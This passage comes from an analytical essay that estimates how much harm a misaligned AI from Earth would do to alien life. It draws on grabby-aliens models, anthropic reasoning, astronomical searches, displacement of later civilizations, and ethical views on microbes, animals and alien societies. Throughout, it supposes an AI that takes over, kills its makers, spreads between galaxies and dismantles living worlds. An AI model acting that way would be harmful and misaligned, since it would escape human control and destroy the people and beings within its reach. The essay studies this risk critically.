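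Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* rebuilt the calculation and ran it under both rules. Its starting assumptions gave about a 50% chance of fewer than one civilization at our level per volume the size of the observable universe. Under SIA, many spacefaring civilizations will almost certainly exist in the region we could ever affect. Under SSA, with a reference class of civilizations that have not yet expanded, there is about an 85% chance that none will exist there. The SSA result contradicts Hanson and colleagues, although they implicitly used the same rule and reference class.

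The two analyses disagree about how to interpret our early date. It would also be typical if planets around long-lived stars can't support advanced life, because then there won't be many later civilizations. Center on Long-Term Risk finds the SSA result very sensitive to this possibility. If someone is certain that such planets can support advanced life, SSA also favours the existence of other spacefaring civilizations within our future reach. Better knowledge of planets around red dwarfs could therefore change the answer under SSA, but would matter much less under SIA.

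In the simulated world that fits our observations best, life needs five hard steps and about 2.5% of civilizations spread. A volume the size of the observable universe contains around 7,000 spreading civilizations, about 300 of them in the part that light from Earth could still reach. Spreading civilizations already control 22% of space in this simulated world, but the chance that light from any of them will reach Earth in the next hundred years is about one in 20 million.

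### How much space an AI from Earth would reach first

The earlier figures for contested space come from a 2019 simulation that combined the Drake equation, the Fermi observation and SIA to estimate how much space would still be unclaimed when probes from Earth arrived. It starts with a range for the share of Earth-like planets that eventually produce a civilization able to travel between galaxies. This range is similar to the one in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, but it uses a deliberately low median for the probability that life begins, so that the starting assumptions do not favour crowding. In the simulation, the formation of Earth-like planets peaks about two billion years after star formation. Civilizations take an average of 4.55 billion years to appear on the planets that produce them, with a standard deviation of one billion. Probes travel at 80% of light speed and stop to regain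 speed every 300 million years.

The first update uses the fact that nobody has arrived in the Milky Way. If n planets were old enough and close enough to have sent probes here by now, and a share f of planets produce civilizations that do so, the chance that none of them did is

(1 − f)ⁿ

The first update nearly eliminates the high values of f and barely affects the low ones. The second update, the self-indication assumption (SIA), multiplies the probability of each value by the expected number of civilizations like ours, which greatly reduces the probability of the low values. Together, the two updates leave a fairly narrow range.

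The simulation then scatters 100,000 points through a sphere that represents about 400 billion galaxies. From the Big Bang until the universe is about 60 billion years old, each point has a small chance in every time step of producing a civilization, which then spreads. The simulation leaves out civilizations that would already have reached Earth, because we know none has. At the end, each point has either a date of first settlement or none, and any date can be compared with when probes leaving Earth today would arrive there.

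At the median value of f, Earth's probes arrive first in only 0.5% of the space they can reach, but the average over all the remaining values of f is 5%. The average is higher because a few emptier scenarios leave Earth much larger shares. For example, a 90% chance of getting 0.5% and a 10% chance of getting 45% would also average about 5%. Other civilizations would already hold the remaining 95% when Earth's probes got there, and would later have settled about two thirds of the 5% if Earth's probes had not.

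The speed of the probes hardly affects the result, provided they keep regaining speed, because two effects roughly cancel out. If everyone travels faster, Earth and its rivals can each reach more space. But more civilizations would also have had time to reach us, so the fact that none has arrived suggests that civilizations are more thinly spread.

Some people reject SIA but accept functional decision theory or something similar. If they care about the total amount of good in the universe, they should act as if SIA were true, because the same choice has more effect in a universe with more copies of us. They should treat the 5% as a weight for making decisions rather than a prediction about where we are.

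Five percent of 10 billion galaxies is 500 million. If these contain a twentieth of the roughly 5 × 10²¹ stars within reach at that speed, and one star in 1,000 has a living planet, the AI would arrive first at about 2.5 × 10¹⁷ living worlds. Competition therefore cuts N, the number of living worlds the AI would reach, by a factor of 20, which is small compared with the uncertainty about how easily life begins.

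Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), Earth might have all the reachable space to itself, but the number of living worlds in it (N) would depend on why no other civilization was there. If life almost never begins, N could be zero. If microbes are common but the later steps toward civilization are hard, N could be 20 times as high as in the crowded universe.

### What the empty sky implies about AIs elsewhere

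If misaligned AIs tend to spread, those from other civilizations should have spread too. If one had surrounded most of a galaxy's stars with solar collectors, infrared telescopes could detect the waste heat. Sandberg and colleagues cite the Ĝ survey of 100,000 galaxies, which found none where a civilization was using more than 85% of the starlight, and only a small number where one might be using more than half. If civilizations were using more than 85% of the starlight in one galaxy in 30,000, and the survey could recognize every case, the chance of finding none would be below 4%.

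This limits the number of spreading AIs per galaxy, but not the share of civilizations that release one. Suppose a million civilizations had reached our level within the surveyed region, early enough for us to see what followed. If even one in 100,000 had released a spreading AI, there would have been about ten cases, and we should probably have seen at least one. But if the region had no civilizations, we would see no cases however likely a civilization is to release such an AI. We can therefore infer little from the lack of sightings about S, the chance that an AI spreads after a takeover, unless we also know how many civilizations have had the opportunity.

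Sandberg and colleagues make the same point about extinction. In their calculation, the Fermi observation lowers the median estimate of the share of planets with life by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, but lowers the median estimate of how long civilizations last by a factor of about two at most. The first estimate changes more because the origin of life was by far the most uncertain input.

SIA gives a gloomier answer. Olson and Ord (2022), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates*, let q be the chance that a civilization at our level goes on to spread between galaxies, and v the greatest practical speed of expansion. SIA favours low values of both, because a universe can hold more civilizations like ours if few of them spread and those that do are slow. If the initial probabilities are P(q) and P(v), SIA changes them to

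P(q) / q and P(v) / v³

rescaled so that each adds up to one. Someone who started with equal confidence in q = 1% and q = 50% would end up 98% confident in the lower value.

An AI that killed its makers and then spread would count as an expanding civilization in this model, and so would raise q. Center on Long-Term Risk notes the same possibility. A low q fits better with AIs that kill their makers and then fail or stay home, with some other disaster, or with civilizations that choose not to expand, so it is not in itself evidence that AI destroys most civilizations. SIA therefore raises the estimated number of civilizations an AI from Earth might find, and lowers the estimated chance that it ever sets out.

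Searches affect the estimates of speed and q differently. Suppose someone is undecided between a top speed of 10% of light speed and 90%. SIA makes the slow speed about 99.9% probable, but a slow expansion would be visible for a long time before it arrived. If a search able to detect 30% of expanding civilizations finds none, the probability of the slow speed falls to 73%. A perfect search that found nothing would cancel SIA's effect on speed but leave its effect on q unchanged. Olson and Ord think the combined shift is strong enough to test SIA, because it amounts to a prediction about future technology.

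Civilizations that expand fast are hard to see because their light arrives only shortly before their probes. In Olson's model, for every expanding civilization that would have reached a given place by now, an average of (1 − v³) / v³ others would be visible from there but would not have arrived, where v is the expansion speed as a fraction of the speed of light. The table uses the density of civilizations that the self-indication assumption (SIA) favours before any search, at which an average of one would have reached a given place by now.

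| Speed (share of light speed) | Average number visible | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 26 | practically zero |
| 50% | 7 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 0.95 | 39% |
| 99% | 0.03 | 97% |

Hanson and colleagues likewise conclude that speeds below about a third of light speed are very unlikely if such civilizations exist and visibly change the space they occupy. Seeing none is thus good evidence against a universe full of slowly expanding AIs, but weak evidence against fast ones. Suppose astronomers did find an expanding civilization three billion light years away, which had only just begun to expand when its light left it. By Olson's formula, it would leave Earth's probes about 13% of the space they could otherwise fill at 80% of light speed.

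All of this assumes we would recognize such an expansion. Sandberg and colleagues allow for a probability p that every search fails for the same reason. Suppose that, under some hypothesis, working searches would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding nothing. If we knew the searches worked, finding nothing would count against the hypothesis by 1,000 to one. But if p is 20%, the chance of finding nothing is at least 20%, so it can count against the hypothesis by at most five to one.

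*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) describes one way the searches might fail. If machines expand without harvesting most of a galaxy's light, the absence of bright waste heat would rule out only the expansions that are easiest to detect. The paper recommends looking for weaker signs and for artifacts in the solar system, and cites a proposal to search images of the Moon. Hanson and colleagues suggest that the borders of subtly altered regions might appear as large circular arcs in the sky. If altered regions are that hard to see, the fact that we haven't seen any no longer sets a minimum speed of expansion, but their estimate of how often expanding civilizations begin still holds if we would notice being inside such a region.

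An expansion that we could fail to detect would leave most starlight uncaptured, so it might spare more of the life on planets' surfaces. Life under the ice of small moons might be no safer, because an AI could mine those moons without dimming the galaxy.

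## Space that other civilizations would have settled

Even if one star in 1,000 had a living planet, most of the systems an AI from Earth occupied would be lifeless. The AI could still do harm there by shutting out alien settlers who would have arrived later, perhaps by a billion years, and preventing the societies they would have founded.

How much harm this does depends on what would have happened without the AI. Humanity might have gone extinct without leaving an AI behind, for example in a pandemic. The region around Earth would then have stayed empty until another civilization reached it, whereas a misaligned AI would keep that civilization out.

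If humans instead keep control of their AI and expand at the same speed, aliens would lose just as much space unless humans chose to share it. Even Soares, who would welcome alien neighbours, doubts that humans should share very much. If humanity held three times as much space as a neighbouring species, he probably wouldn't give away a third of it to make the shares equal. Displacement is therefore mainly a reason to think a misaligned AI would be worse than human extinction that leaves no successor. It is a much weaker reason to think a misaligned AI would be worse than a future run by humans.

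### Neighbours who would have come later

One forum post illustrates this argument with a simplified example in which there is on average one technological civilization for every 100 galaxies, and each can reach its own 100 galaxies and those of its neighbours. An AI that took over Earth would probably also take the surrounding 100 galaxies, turn them into something like paperclips and keep the neighbours out. If an engineered disease killed everyone instead, a neighbour could eventually settle those galaxies, even if intelligence never evolved on Earth again. The writer thinks there is a decent chance that aliens would share some human values, such as fun and learning, because evolution favoured these in humans and might favour them elsewhere.

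Hanson and colleagues' estimates would put the neighbours much farther away than in the example. They would arrive later, but the argument still works if they can arrive before the expansion of space puts the region out of reach.

The delay would waste some resources, because stars burn their fuel whether or not anyone uses it. Settlers who came a billion years later would find about 1% less hydrogen in a star like the Sun. If they could collect only starlight, they would have missed roughly a tenth of what the star gives off in its ten-billion-year life.

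One commenter on the post thought that many AI disasters would leave plenty of room for aliens, because an AI that kills everyone and then expands is only one way such a disaster could go. The commenter would not put more than 90% probability on any particular feature of a disaster caused by a technology that nobody has built yet. This objection concerns S, the chance that the AI spreads. A lower S reduces the expected harm from displacement in the same proportion as every other expected harm to aliens.

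Another commenter said the argument also assumes that the AI would get far enough to stop other civilizations, that aliens would otherwise have settled the region, and that their values would be close enough to ours. The writer replied that the AI wouldn't have to go very far, since aliens would lose something even if it took only a few galaxies. But the writer accepted that the argument would matter less if civilizations were so rare that none could ever reach this region.

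A third commenter thought the argument might work even if alien values were nothing like ours, for a reason similar to Turchin's. People who protect space for aliens with different values have some evidence that such aliens elsewhere are protecting space for civilizations that share our values. But the aliens whose values differ most from ours might be the least likely to reason as we do.

### How much space others would have settled

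In the 2019 simulation of expanding civilizations, others would eventually have settled 64% of the space that Earth's probes reach first, and the other 36% would have stayed empty. The work's summary rounds these shares to about 70% and 30%. Earth's probes would reach 500 million galaxies first, and other civilizations would otherwise have settled about 320 million of them.

The 64% changes with the assumptions, but not dramatically.

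| Version of the simulation | Share others would have settled |
|---|---|
| Main version | 64% |
| Civilizations take 2 to 4.55 billion years to appear on a planet | 60% |
| Civilizations take 4.55 to 8 billion years | 73% |
| Probes travel at 80% of light speed but never regain lost speed | 51% |
| Probes travel at 50% of light speed, and expansions are visible from afar | 56% |
| Planets form earlier and civilizations appear quickly | 49% |
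| Planets form later and civilizations appear slowly | 81% |

If most civilizations have yet to appear, they would eventually settle nearly all the space that Earth left empty. The self-indication assumption (SIA) favours later dates for their appearance. Combined with how much space Earth would get in each case, it gives the version with late planets about 7.5 times the weight of the main version, which gets about six times the weight of the version with early planets. If we accept SIA, the true share may therefore be nearer the top of the table.

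The 64% average weights each scenario by its probability and by how much space Earth's probes would get, so the emptier scenarios count for more. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the universe is crowded, in which case Earth's probes get 0.5% of the accessible space and other civilizations would have settled all of that share. In the other 10% of cases, Earth's probes get 45%, and others would have settled 60% of that. Weighting the two scenarios only by probability gives an average of 96%. But nearly all the space Earth could expect to get comes from the second scenario, so others would have settled only 64% of the total expected space.

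In *Evaluating the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis*, Riché (2025) gives a best guess that other civilizations would take 84% or more of humanity's space anyway, and he uses the 64% figure as a cautious alternative. He got the 84% by measuring areas in a chart from the Center on Long-Term Risk's model of expanding civilizations. He calls the idea that others would take most of this space the Civ-Saturation Hypothesis.

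Both figures are weighted toward scenarios in which Earth would get more space, so the gap between them comes from the models rather than the weighting. In the 2019 simulation, civilizations appear within eight billion years of their planet's formation. Center on Long-Term Risk's model allows for planets that stay habitable much longer, so civilizations can appear later, which probably accounts for part of the gap. When Riché weights the scenarios only by how many copies of us they contain, the 84% rises to about 90%.

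Riché's 84% figure also depends on evidential decision theory, under which people should choose the action that would be the best news about the world. Exact copies of us will choose whatever we choose, so our choice is also evidence about theirs. The figure therefore gives extra weight to crowded universes, which contain more copies of us. Someone who rejects SIA can use it to weigh decisions, but not as a forecast.

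Causal decision theory counts only the effects an action causes. Riché finds the hypothesis mostly wrong if people use this theory and ignore their copies. Others would then take at most 50% of the space on the newer model, and at most about 1% on the starting assumptions of the 2019 simulation. He argues that someone unsure which theory is right should mostly follow evidential decision theory, because it multiplies the stakes by the number of copies. He admits that this isn't fully rigorous, and the same reasoning would favor any theory under which more is at stake.

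Neither estimate includes settlers who might come from Earth itself. If humans died out but animals survived, another species might build spacecraft during the one to two billion years that Riché thinks Earth will stay habitable. Most of the galaxies reachable today would still be reachable then, though other civilizations might have taken many of them. An AI that dismantled Earth would displace this species too. But in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen finds it reasonably plausible that evolution rarely produces a technological culture that builds on itself over generations. In that case, humans would probably have no replacement on Earth.

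### Whether aliens would want what we want

Displacing another civilization is a loss only if it would have done something worthwhile with the space. In *Parfit + Singer + Aliens = ?*, Tabarrok (2022) assumes that it would. He imagines an astronomer finding city lights on a planet orbiting the nearest star, which would suggest that the Galaxy has billions of civilizations. He argues that if alien lives matter as much as human ones, humanity's survival would make little difference to the far future, because other civilizations would settle the space that humans left empty.

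A misaligned AI would leave no empty space for other civilizations to settle. One commenter made this point in reply to Tabarrok, saying that such an AI threatens the aliens within its reach as well as everyone on Earth. Tabarrok's argument therefore makes extinction without a successor seem less bad, but a misaligned AI is still as bad as before, or worse.

Other commenters disagreed about whether aliens would produce much value. One thought humans were more likely to, since the idea of value in question is a human one. Another replied that moral truths might be like mathematics, in which case intelligent aliens would be as likely to discover them as we are. The second commenter added that if there are no such truths, humanity's descendants would probably drift away from our values over billions of years anyway.

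In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz favor space being settled by humans rather than by other civilizations. They assume that what each of us would want after long and careful reflection depends partly on human culture and the structure of human brains. A civilization descended from humans would then be more likely to want the same things than one that evolved elsewhere. They think the goals of other civilizations are far more likely to be unrelated to ours than exactly opposed to them, because there are so many possible goals.

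Aliens whose goals are unrelated to ours might fill their galaxies with something we would consider worthless. If an AI from Earth displaced them, they would lose something they valued, though by our standards nothing of value would be lost. Anyone who thinks it matters whether beings get what they want, whatever that is, would have to count the aliens' loss.

### The case that civilizations are much alike

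Riché also defends the Civ-Similarity Hypothesis, the claim that humanity's descendants and other spacefaring civilizations would produce about the same expected value per unit of resources. He argues that nobody can predict what a civilization will be doing in a billion years from what its ancestors were like, so we should assume that ours is about average until we find strong evidence that humans are unusual.

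He also argues that the civilizations which matter most resemble one another. Most of the space will go to the ones that start early and in large numbers, and he thinks these have won a series of races. The first is between kinds of chemistry, which he expects carbon and water to win, and the next is between planets. A planet that is too small loses its air and cools too quickly for its crust to keep moving, while one that is too large ends up with an atmosphere of mostly hydrogen and helium. Later races are between species, regions, governments and companies. At the end, a small group has most of the influence over what the civilization becomes. He suggests that on Earth this might be the ten most influential people in AI, or the top 10,000 if power is more spread out.

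Evolution might also make civilizations' values more alike. Animals that enjoy food and dislike injury tend to survive, so pleasure and pain could be common. Any society that attempts large projects has to deal with members who take the benefits without contributing, and norms of fairness and punishment help. Riché claims only that aliens' values would vary less than people tend to assume, not that aliens would share our morality.

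His races seem to be better evidence of what aliens can do than of whom they care about. A species could reward honesty among its own members and still farm another species in terrible conditions, as humans have done. If the hypothesis were true because most civilizations behave like this, the settlers would be similar to us but not necessarily good.

One critic pointed out that people on Earth can influence the human future but not what aliens do. This matters for deciding what to work on, but it doesn't affect how valuable the displaced settlers would have been. The critic also asked whether letting a misaligned AI loose would differ much from letting another civilization take over. Riché answered that alien civilizations have a chance of aligning their own AIs. A takeover by a misaligned AI from Earth would remove that chance for the space around us.

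### Settlers that are themselves misaligned AIs

Some of the settlers would probably be AIs that had escaped their makers' control. In 2022 Soares guessed that a third of technologically advanced alien species destroy themselves by building such AIs. He had no strong argument for the figure, but he thought many species might be smarter or better coordinated than humans, or might have less reason to rush.

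Suppose an AI from Earth takes 100 galaxies, and others would have settled 64 of them. If misaligned alien AIs would have held a third of those 64, and the space they hold is worthless, the AI from Earth prevents valuable settlement of about 43 galaxies. If they would have held nine tenths, the number falls to about six. Misaligned AIs' share of space could be higher than a third even if Soares is right about the number of species, because successful civilizations might choose to leave some galaxies alone while the AIs that escaped took everything they could reach.

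A misaligned AI from Earth can displace other civilizations only if alignment has failed here, and that failure would be evidence that alignment often fails elsewhere. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy, so that 10% of civilizations fail at it, or hard, so that 90% do. Before learning Earth's outcome, we would expect half of the others to fail. If Earth fails, the hard view becomes nine times as likely as the easy one, and we should expect 82% of the others to fail. The harm from displacement is therefore smaller in the worlds where it happens than an estimate made beforehand would suggest.

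### Soares's odds

Soares also gave odds for how good such futures would be. He described them as off the cuff and warned that some might be inconsistent. If humanity never builds a superintelligence, a scenario he considers implausible, he thought there was a 50% chance that evolved aliens would eventually overpower us, a 30% chance that a misaligned AI built by aliens would, and a 20% chance that humans would keep their part of the universe.

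Across these three possibilities, he gave about a 39% chance to futures at least "pretty good", about 58% to futures he called "meh", most of them with nobody conscious, and about 3% to a weak dystopia. He gave less than half a percent to a strong dystopia, in which something actively works against everything humans value.

These totals limit what he can have thought about evolved aliens. If every future run by humans were at least pretty good, and none run by a misaligned AI were, aliens would have to supply the other 19 percentage points out of their 50, so about 39% of their futures would be at least pretty good. If they also accounted for every weak dystopia, about 6% of their futures would be dystopian.

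He was much more pessimistic about misaligned AI. He thought that if someone made hundreds of unrelated superintelligent AIs at random, there was about a 90% chance that fewer than 1% would be conscious. He expected a misaligned AI to leave a wasteland. He thought aliens were more likely to care about some of the things humans care about because evolution shaped both, whereas AI training rewards skill at the tasks its makers choose.

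He wasn't confident that aliens would be conscious either. If his understanding of consciousness contains no large mistakes, he put the odds that many advanced species are conscious, as opposed to few, at between 1:2 and 1:3. He put the chance of such mistakes at about one in four. But he also thought that humans might, on reflection, prefer a universe with fascinating unconscious aliens to an empty one, in which case the loss of an unconscious civilization could still matter.

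### When displacement prevents harm

*Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (Tomasik, 2011) argues that settling space would probably increase total suffering, even if human values guided it. The paper is about settlers from Earth, but if aliens would be no kinder than humans, keeping them out of a region might prevent more suffering than happiness.

Alien settlers could cause widespread suffering through indifference, even if they weren't cruel. Brauner and Grosse-Holz note that powerful beings might create huge numbers of powerless ones as tools, such as digital workers, minds simulated for experiments, or insects spread across planets to make them habitable. These could far outnumber their makers, and if the makers didn't care about them, their lives might be mostly bad. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that even a little concern could prevent much of this suffering, at least for minds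 designed from scratch, but alien settlers might lack that concern.

Let d be the share of the AI's space that others would have settled, A the value they would have produced per galaxy, and M the value the AI produces per galaxy. If an empty galaxy has a value of zero, the AI changes the total value by

M − d × A

for each galaxy it takes. With d at 64%, the results for 100 galaxies are as follows.

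| Settlers' value per galaxy | AI's value per galaxy | Total without the AI | Total with the AI | Change due to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0 | +64 | 0 | −64 |
| +1 | −1 | +64 | −100 | −164 |
| −1 | 0 | −64 | 0 | +64 |
| −1 | −1 | −64 | −100 | −36 |
| −2 | −1 | −128 | −100 | +28 |

If the AI produces nothing good or bad, displacing other civilizations is a benefit whenever they would have done more harm than good. If the AI causes suffering, displacement is a benefit only if those civilizations would have been sufficiently worse per galaxy than the AI, because the AI also fills galaxies they would have left empty. If they would have settled 64% of the AI's galaxies, they have to be about 1.6 times as bad per galaxy. With Riché's figure of 84%, they have to be about 1.2 times as bad.

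A small chance of terrible settlers can also make the expected value of alien settlement negative. If settlers have a 90% chance of being worth +1 per galaxy and a 10% chance of being worth −10, their expected value is −0.1, and an AI that produced nothing would be slightly better. Under the limits from Soares's odds, 39% of alien futures are worth +1, 6% are dystopian and the rest are worth nothing, so the expected value is negative only if a dystopia is more than 6.5 times as bad as a good future is good. Someone who thinks that no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering would accept that ratio, and would have to consider it a benefit if an AI that feels nothing displaced the aliens.

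## How much different kinds of alien life count

V, the moral weight of an average living world, depends on what lives there and on which ethical view is right. Suppose an AI from Earth dismantles three worlds. The first is an icy moon with only microbes, in an ocean under its surface. The second has forests, fish and land animals, but no language or tools. The third has a Bronze Age society of 50 million people, who aren't human but talk, plan and mourn. The main ethical views disagree about how much moral value is lost in each case.

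| View | Icy moon | Animal planet | Bronze Age planet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien life matters only as a source of knowledge | What scientists could have learned from the microbes | What they could have learned from the animals and plants | The same, plus a history and its languages |
| All life has value | An ecosystem, perhaps with its own separate origin | A richer ecosystem | An ecosystem and a people |
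| Only sentient beings count (those that can feel) | Nothing | Animal lives, which may be good or bad on balance | The lives of 50 million people, and the animals |
| Possible futures count too | A small chance of animals and civilizations | A larger chance of a civilization | Everything the people's descendants would have done |

Probably only a tiny share of planets with life have civilizations. Earth has had life for about four billion years, animals for about 600 million and farming for about 10,000. If other planets had similar histories and the AI reached them at random points, it would find about 60,000 planets with animals but no farming, and 340,000 with only microbes, for every planet with farming. The planets with animals would then account for as much of the total loss as the civilizations even if each mattered only a sixty-thousandth as much as a planet with a civilization.

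### Existing duties to alien microbes

Article IX of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty requires states to avoid the "harmful contamination" of other worlds but does not define the phrase. The international Committee on Space Research supplies the details in its planetary protection policy (COSPAR, 2026). The policy is not legally binding, but the major space agencies follow it.

The precautions depend on the target and the type of mission. The 2026 version adds a category for icy worlds, which are round bodies with an outer layer of mostly water ice. A mission to an icy world has to meet the stricter standards unless its team can justify an exception. The main test is temperature, because no known organism from Earth can reproduce below −28 °C.

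COSPAR gives two reasons for these precautions. Contamination could ruin research into the origin of life, and material brought back from space could harm Earth. Neither reason is about what is good for the microbes. The protection also expires after 50 years for a Mars mission and 1,000 years for icy worlds. *A Philosophical Outlook on Potential Conflicts* (Persson, 2018) points out that a time limit makes sense if alien life matters only as something to study, but is very hard to justify if that life matters in any other way.

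In 2006, the US National Academy of Sciences also asked whether planetary protection rules should protect Mars itself as well as the science. *Ethical Considerations for Planetary Protection in Space Exploration* (Rummel, Race and Horneck, 2012) describes a 2010 COSPAR workshop on the subject at Princeton. The 2026 policy still has the original two purposes.

These grounds would give little reason to object if an AI killed everyone on Earth and then mined the icy moon. No human scientists would be left to learn from the microbes, and if the AI had studied them carefully first, the knowledge would survive.

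### Whether microbes matter in themselves

*Duties to Extraterrestrial Microscopic Organisms* (Cockell, 2005) argues that microbes deserve moral consideration because they have rudimentary interests, whether or not they are related to life on Earth. For example, many swim towards nutrients and away from chemicals that would damage them. People kill huge numbers of microbes whenever they wash their hands, though, and Cockell's *Planetary protection* accepts that the ethic can only be theoretical for individual microbes. It could still apply in practice to communities of microbes and whole ecosystems, which the AI would also destroy.

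It is harder to explain why a microbe on an icy moon should matter more than a nearly identical one in a kitchen sink. Milligan (2021), in *The Ethics of Biocontamination*, answers that a thing's value depends partly on its history and our relation to it. People want to see an original Titian painting rather than a perfect copy. Similarly, the only life native to a moon has a history that no kitchen microbe shares. Randolph and McKay (2011), in *Protecting and Expanding the Richness and Diversity of Life*, add that people have to kill some living things on Earth to survive and flourish, but do not have to go to other worlds and kill what lives there.

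Milligan also argues that a victim can be harmed without noticing. For example, someone whose partner is secretly unfaithful has a worse life, even if they never find out. For beings that never notice anything, he adapts a thought experiment by Richard Routley in which the last human wantonly devastates the Earth. If no sentient creature is left and the devastation still seems wrong, something other than sentient creatures must matter.

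That intuition may come from disliking the vandal. We can think badly of someone who smashes things for fun without thinking that the vandal owed the things anything, and an AI that mined a moon for its material wouldn't be doing it for fun. One critic of such arguments also distinguishes being valuable from having moral standing. A cathedral may be valuable for its own sake, but burning it down doesn't wrong it. The awe people feel at a billion-year-old ecosystem seems to support only the claim that the ecosystem is valuable. On that reading, destroying the icy moon would be a real loss but wouldn't wrong anyone or anything.

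Randolph and McKay want space policy to protect and expand the richness and diversity of life. They would let scientists kill some alien microbes for research, after a period of study without contact, provided the species and its ecosystem survived. An AI that took apart a moon with such microbes would clearly fail this standard. If diversity is what matters, the harm isn't proportional to the number of moons destroyed. If life had spread between stars and 1,000 moons had nearly the same microbes, destroying 999 of the moons would reduce diversity only a little, while destroying the last would reduce it a lot. An AI that mined everything it could reach would wipe out this kind of life entirely, unless some of it existed beyond the AI's reach.

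Some people value untouched places whether or not anything lives there. Fogg (1999) compares four theories of environmental ethics and finds that only this view, preservationism, could make settling space immoral if there is no alien life. A preservationist would count every barren planet the AI mined as a loss, even if no aliens existed. But a preservationist would object to human settlers for the same reason, so the AI's misalignment would add little to the harm.

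### Whether wild animals' lives are worth living

If only sentient beings count, the icy moon has no value in itself, and the animal planet might have great value or negative value.

Many animals produce far more young than can survive. If a fish lays a million eggs in her life and the population stays level, on average two of them grow up to replace their parents. Nearly all the others starve or get eaten, many within days. If the young can feel and their short lives contain more pain than pleasure, the survivors' good years might not make up for that suffering. Alien species might well evolve through the same kind of overproduction.

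It would follow that an AI that blocked a planet's sunlight could reduce suffering. The animals would die of hunger or cold, but they would all have died anyway, often just as painfully. If life there would otherwise have continued for hundreds of millions of years, the suffering in their last months would be tiny compared with the suffering prevented.

But it is still unclear how bad life in the wild is. In 1995 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng published an evolutionary model in which animals probably experienced more suffering than enjoyment, because far more of them fail to survive and reproduce than succeed. In 2019 he and Zach Groff found an error in the model. In the corrected version, either suffering or enjoyment could be greater. The age at which animals begin to feel also matters. A fish larva that dies on its second day may feel nothing, and if most of the young die that early, whether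 suffering exceeds enjoyment would depend on the survivors' lives.

Even if the animals' lives are bad on average, killing them all might not be right. A believer in animal rights would deny that anyone may exterminate a species for its own good. Someone who cares only about suffering might prefer to wait, since a kinder civilization could later relieve it, which the philosopher David Pearce calls a cosmic rescue mission. Tomasik, who takes wild-animal suffering very seriously, thinks such missions are unlikely. But extinction is irreversible, and an AI killing the animals for raw materials would do so whether or not they were miserable.

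Nobody can therefore say with much confidence whether V is positive or negative for the animal planet. Such planets may outnumber civilizations by tens of thousands to one, so for anyone who simply adds up pleasure and pain, the sign of V on these planets could decide whether the total harm to existing alien life is positive or negative.

The argument is much weaker for the Bronze Age planet. Its people can judge their own lives, and humans in similar conditions mostly wanted to go on living. *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity* (Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman, 2011) distinguishes a universalist ethic, which gives a life or a pleasure the same value in any civilization, from an ethic that values only human things. A universalist who cares about sentient lives would count 50 million alien deaths much like 50 million human deaths, while someone who valued only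 human things would give them no weight. It is hard to see, though, why being human should matter so much in itself.

### The futures these worlds might have had

The microbes on the icy moon could have intelligent descendants. If one microbial world in a million eventually produced a civilization, an AI that ruined a million such worlds would prevent one civilization on average. The chance might be lower for life under ice, which could not make fire or see the stars.

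Milligan tries to separate the value of microbes from the value of what they might become. He asks whether we would prefer an empty universe or one with only microbes and no prospect of anything else, and thinks most people would choose the microbes. If he is right, microbes have some value apart from their potential, though the choice doesn't show how much. Anyone convinced that animals mostly suffer should think it bad that microbes might evolve into animals, unless a later civilization would do enough good to outweigh the suffering.

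Counting possible futures changes the estimate of harm most for the Bronze Age planet. If its population would have stayed at 50 million for a million years, with each person living 50 years, a trillion people would have lived there. The AI would kill one generation and prevent about 20,000 later ones.

### Causing harm and failing to create good

A total utilitarian, who ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's well-being, would count all 20,000 generations. Others hold that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. On this view, preventing people from being born isn't worse for them, because they never exist, so only the generation the AI kills counts as a loss.

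That generation might not exist yet when the AI leaves Earth. Probes travelling at 80% of light speed would take 125 years to reach a planet 100 light years away. By then, everyone alive there at the launch would probably have died of natural causes, so the victims would be their descendants. Those same descendants would be born whether or not anyone on Earth built the AI, because it could not affect their planet until its light or its probes arrived. The AI would therefore make particular people worse off than they would otherwise have been, whereas most choices about the distant human future also change which people are born.

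Many people also think that causing a harm is worse than failing to provide a benefit of the same size. If a plague were about to kill the Bronze Age society and humans could send a cure at enormous expense, sending it would be generous, but many would deny that it was a duty. Far fewer would deny a duty not to release an AI that would kill the same people. The case is less clear if an AI takes space that other civilizations would have settled. It would deprive settlers who already existed of something they were about to have. But if it prevented future settlers from ever evolving, they would lose nothing on the view that people who never exist can't be worse off.

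This distinction also affects C, the share of the loss that would not have happened anyway. A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, would say that an AI from Earth did little extra damage if another AI would have destroyed the planet a year later. But we don't excuse a murderer because the victim had only a year to live. So for someone who objects mainly to the killing, the harm may be much larger than the formula gives.

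### A risk the victims cannot refuse

The made-up chances given at the start were 10% for a takeover, 50% for the AI spreading and 90% for it ruining a living world it reached. Multiplied together, they give each inhabited planet in the AI's path a 4.5% chance of being ruined. Americans face roughly a 1% lifetime chance of dying in a car crash, and most accept it because they benefit from driving. The Bronze Age farmers would get no benefit from AI on Earth, and nobody could ask them whether they accept the risk.

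Utilitarians give this lack of consent no weight of its own. They would add the expected deaths to the other harms and might approve of building the AI if the expected benefits were large enough. On a rights-based view, exposing people to a serious risk without their consent can wrong them even if the benefits outweigh the harms. Defenders of this view have to allow small risks, because otherwise nobody could fly a plane over a village. They usually justify such risks by saying that the villagers also benefit from air travel and impose similar risks on others. This justification doesn't apply to the aliens, who neither share in the benefits of the AI nor impose similar risks on us.

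The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism also gives their position extra weight. On his account, an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject every set of principles that permitted it. A farmer who faced a 4.5% chance of losing everything, with nothing in return, would seem to have a strong reason to reject a principle that allowed the risk. But a patient on Earth whom a new AI might cure would have a strong complaint about delaying it. The farmer's complaint would be weaker if the risk to each planet were one in a billion. Contractualists disagree about whether billions of people with the same small complaint could outweigh one person with a large one.

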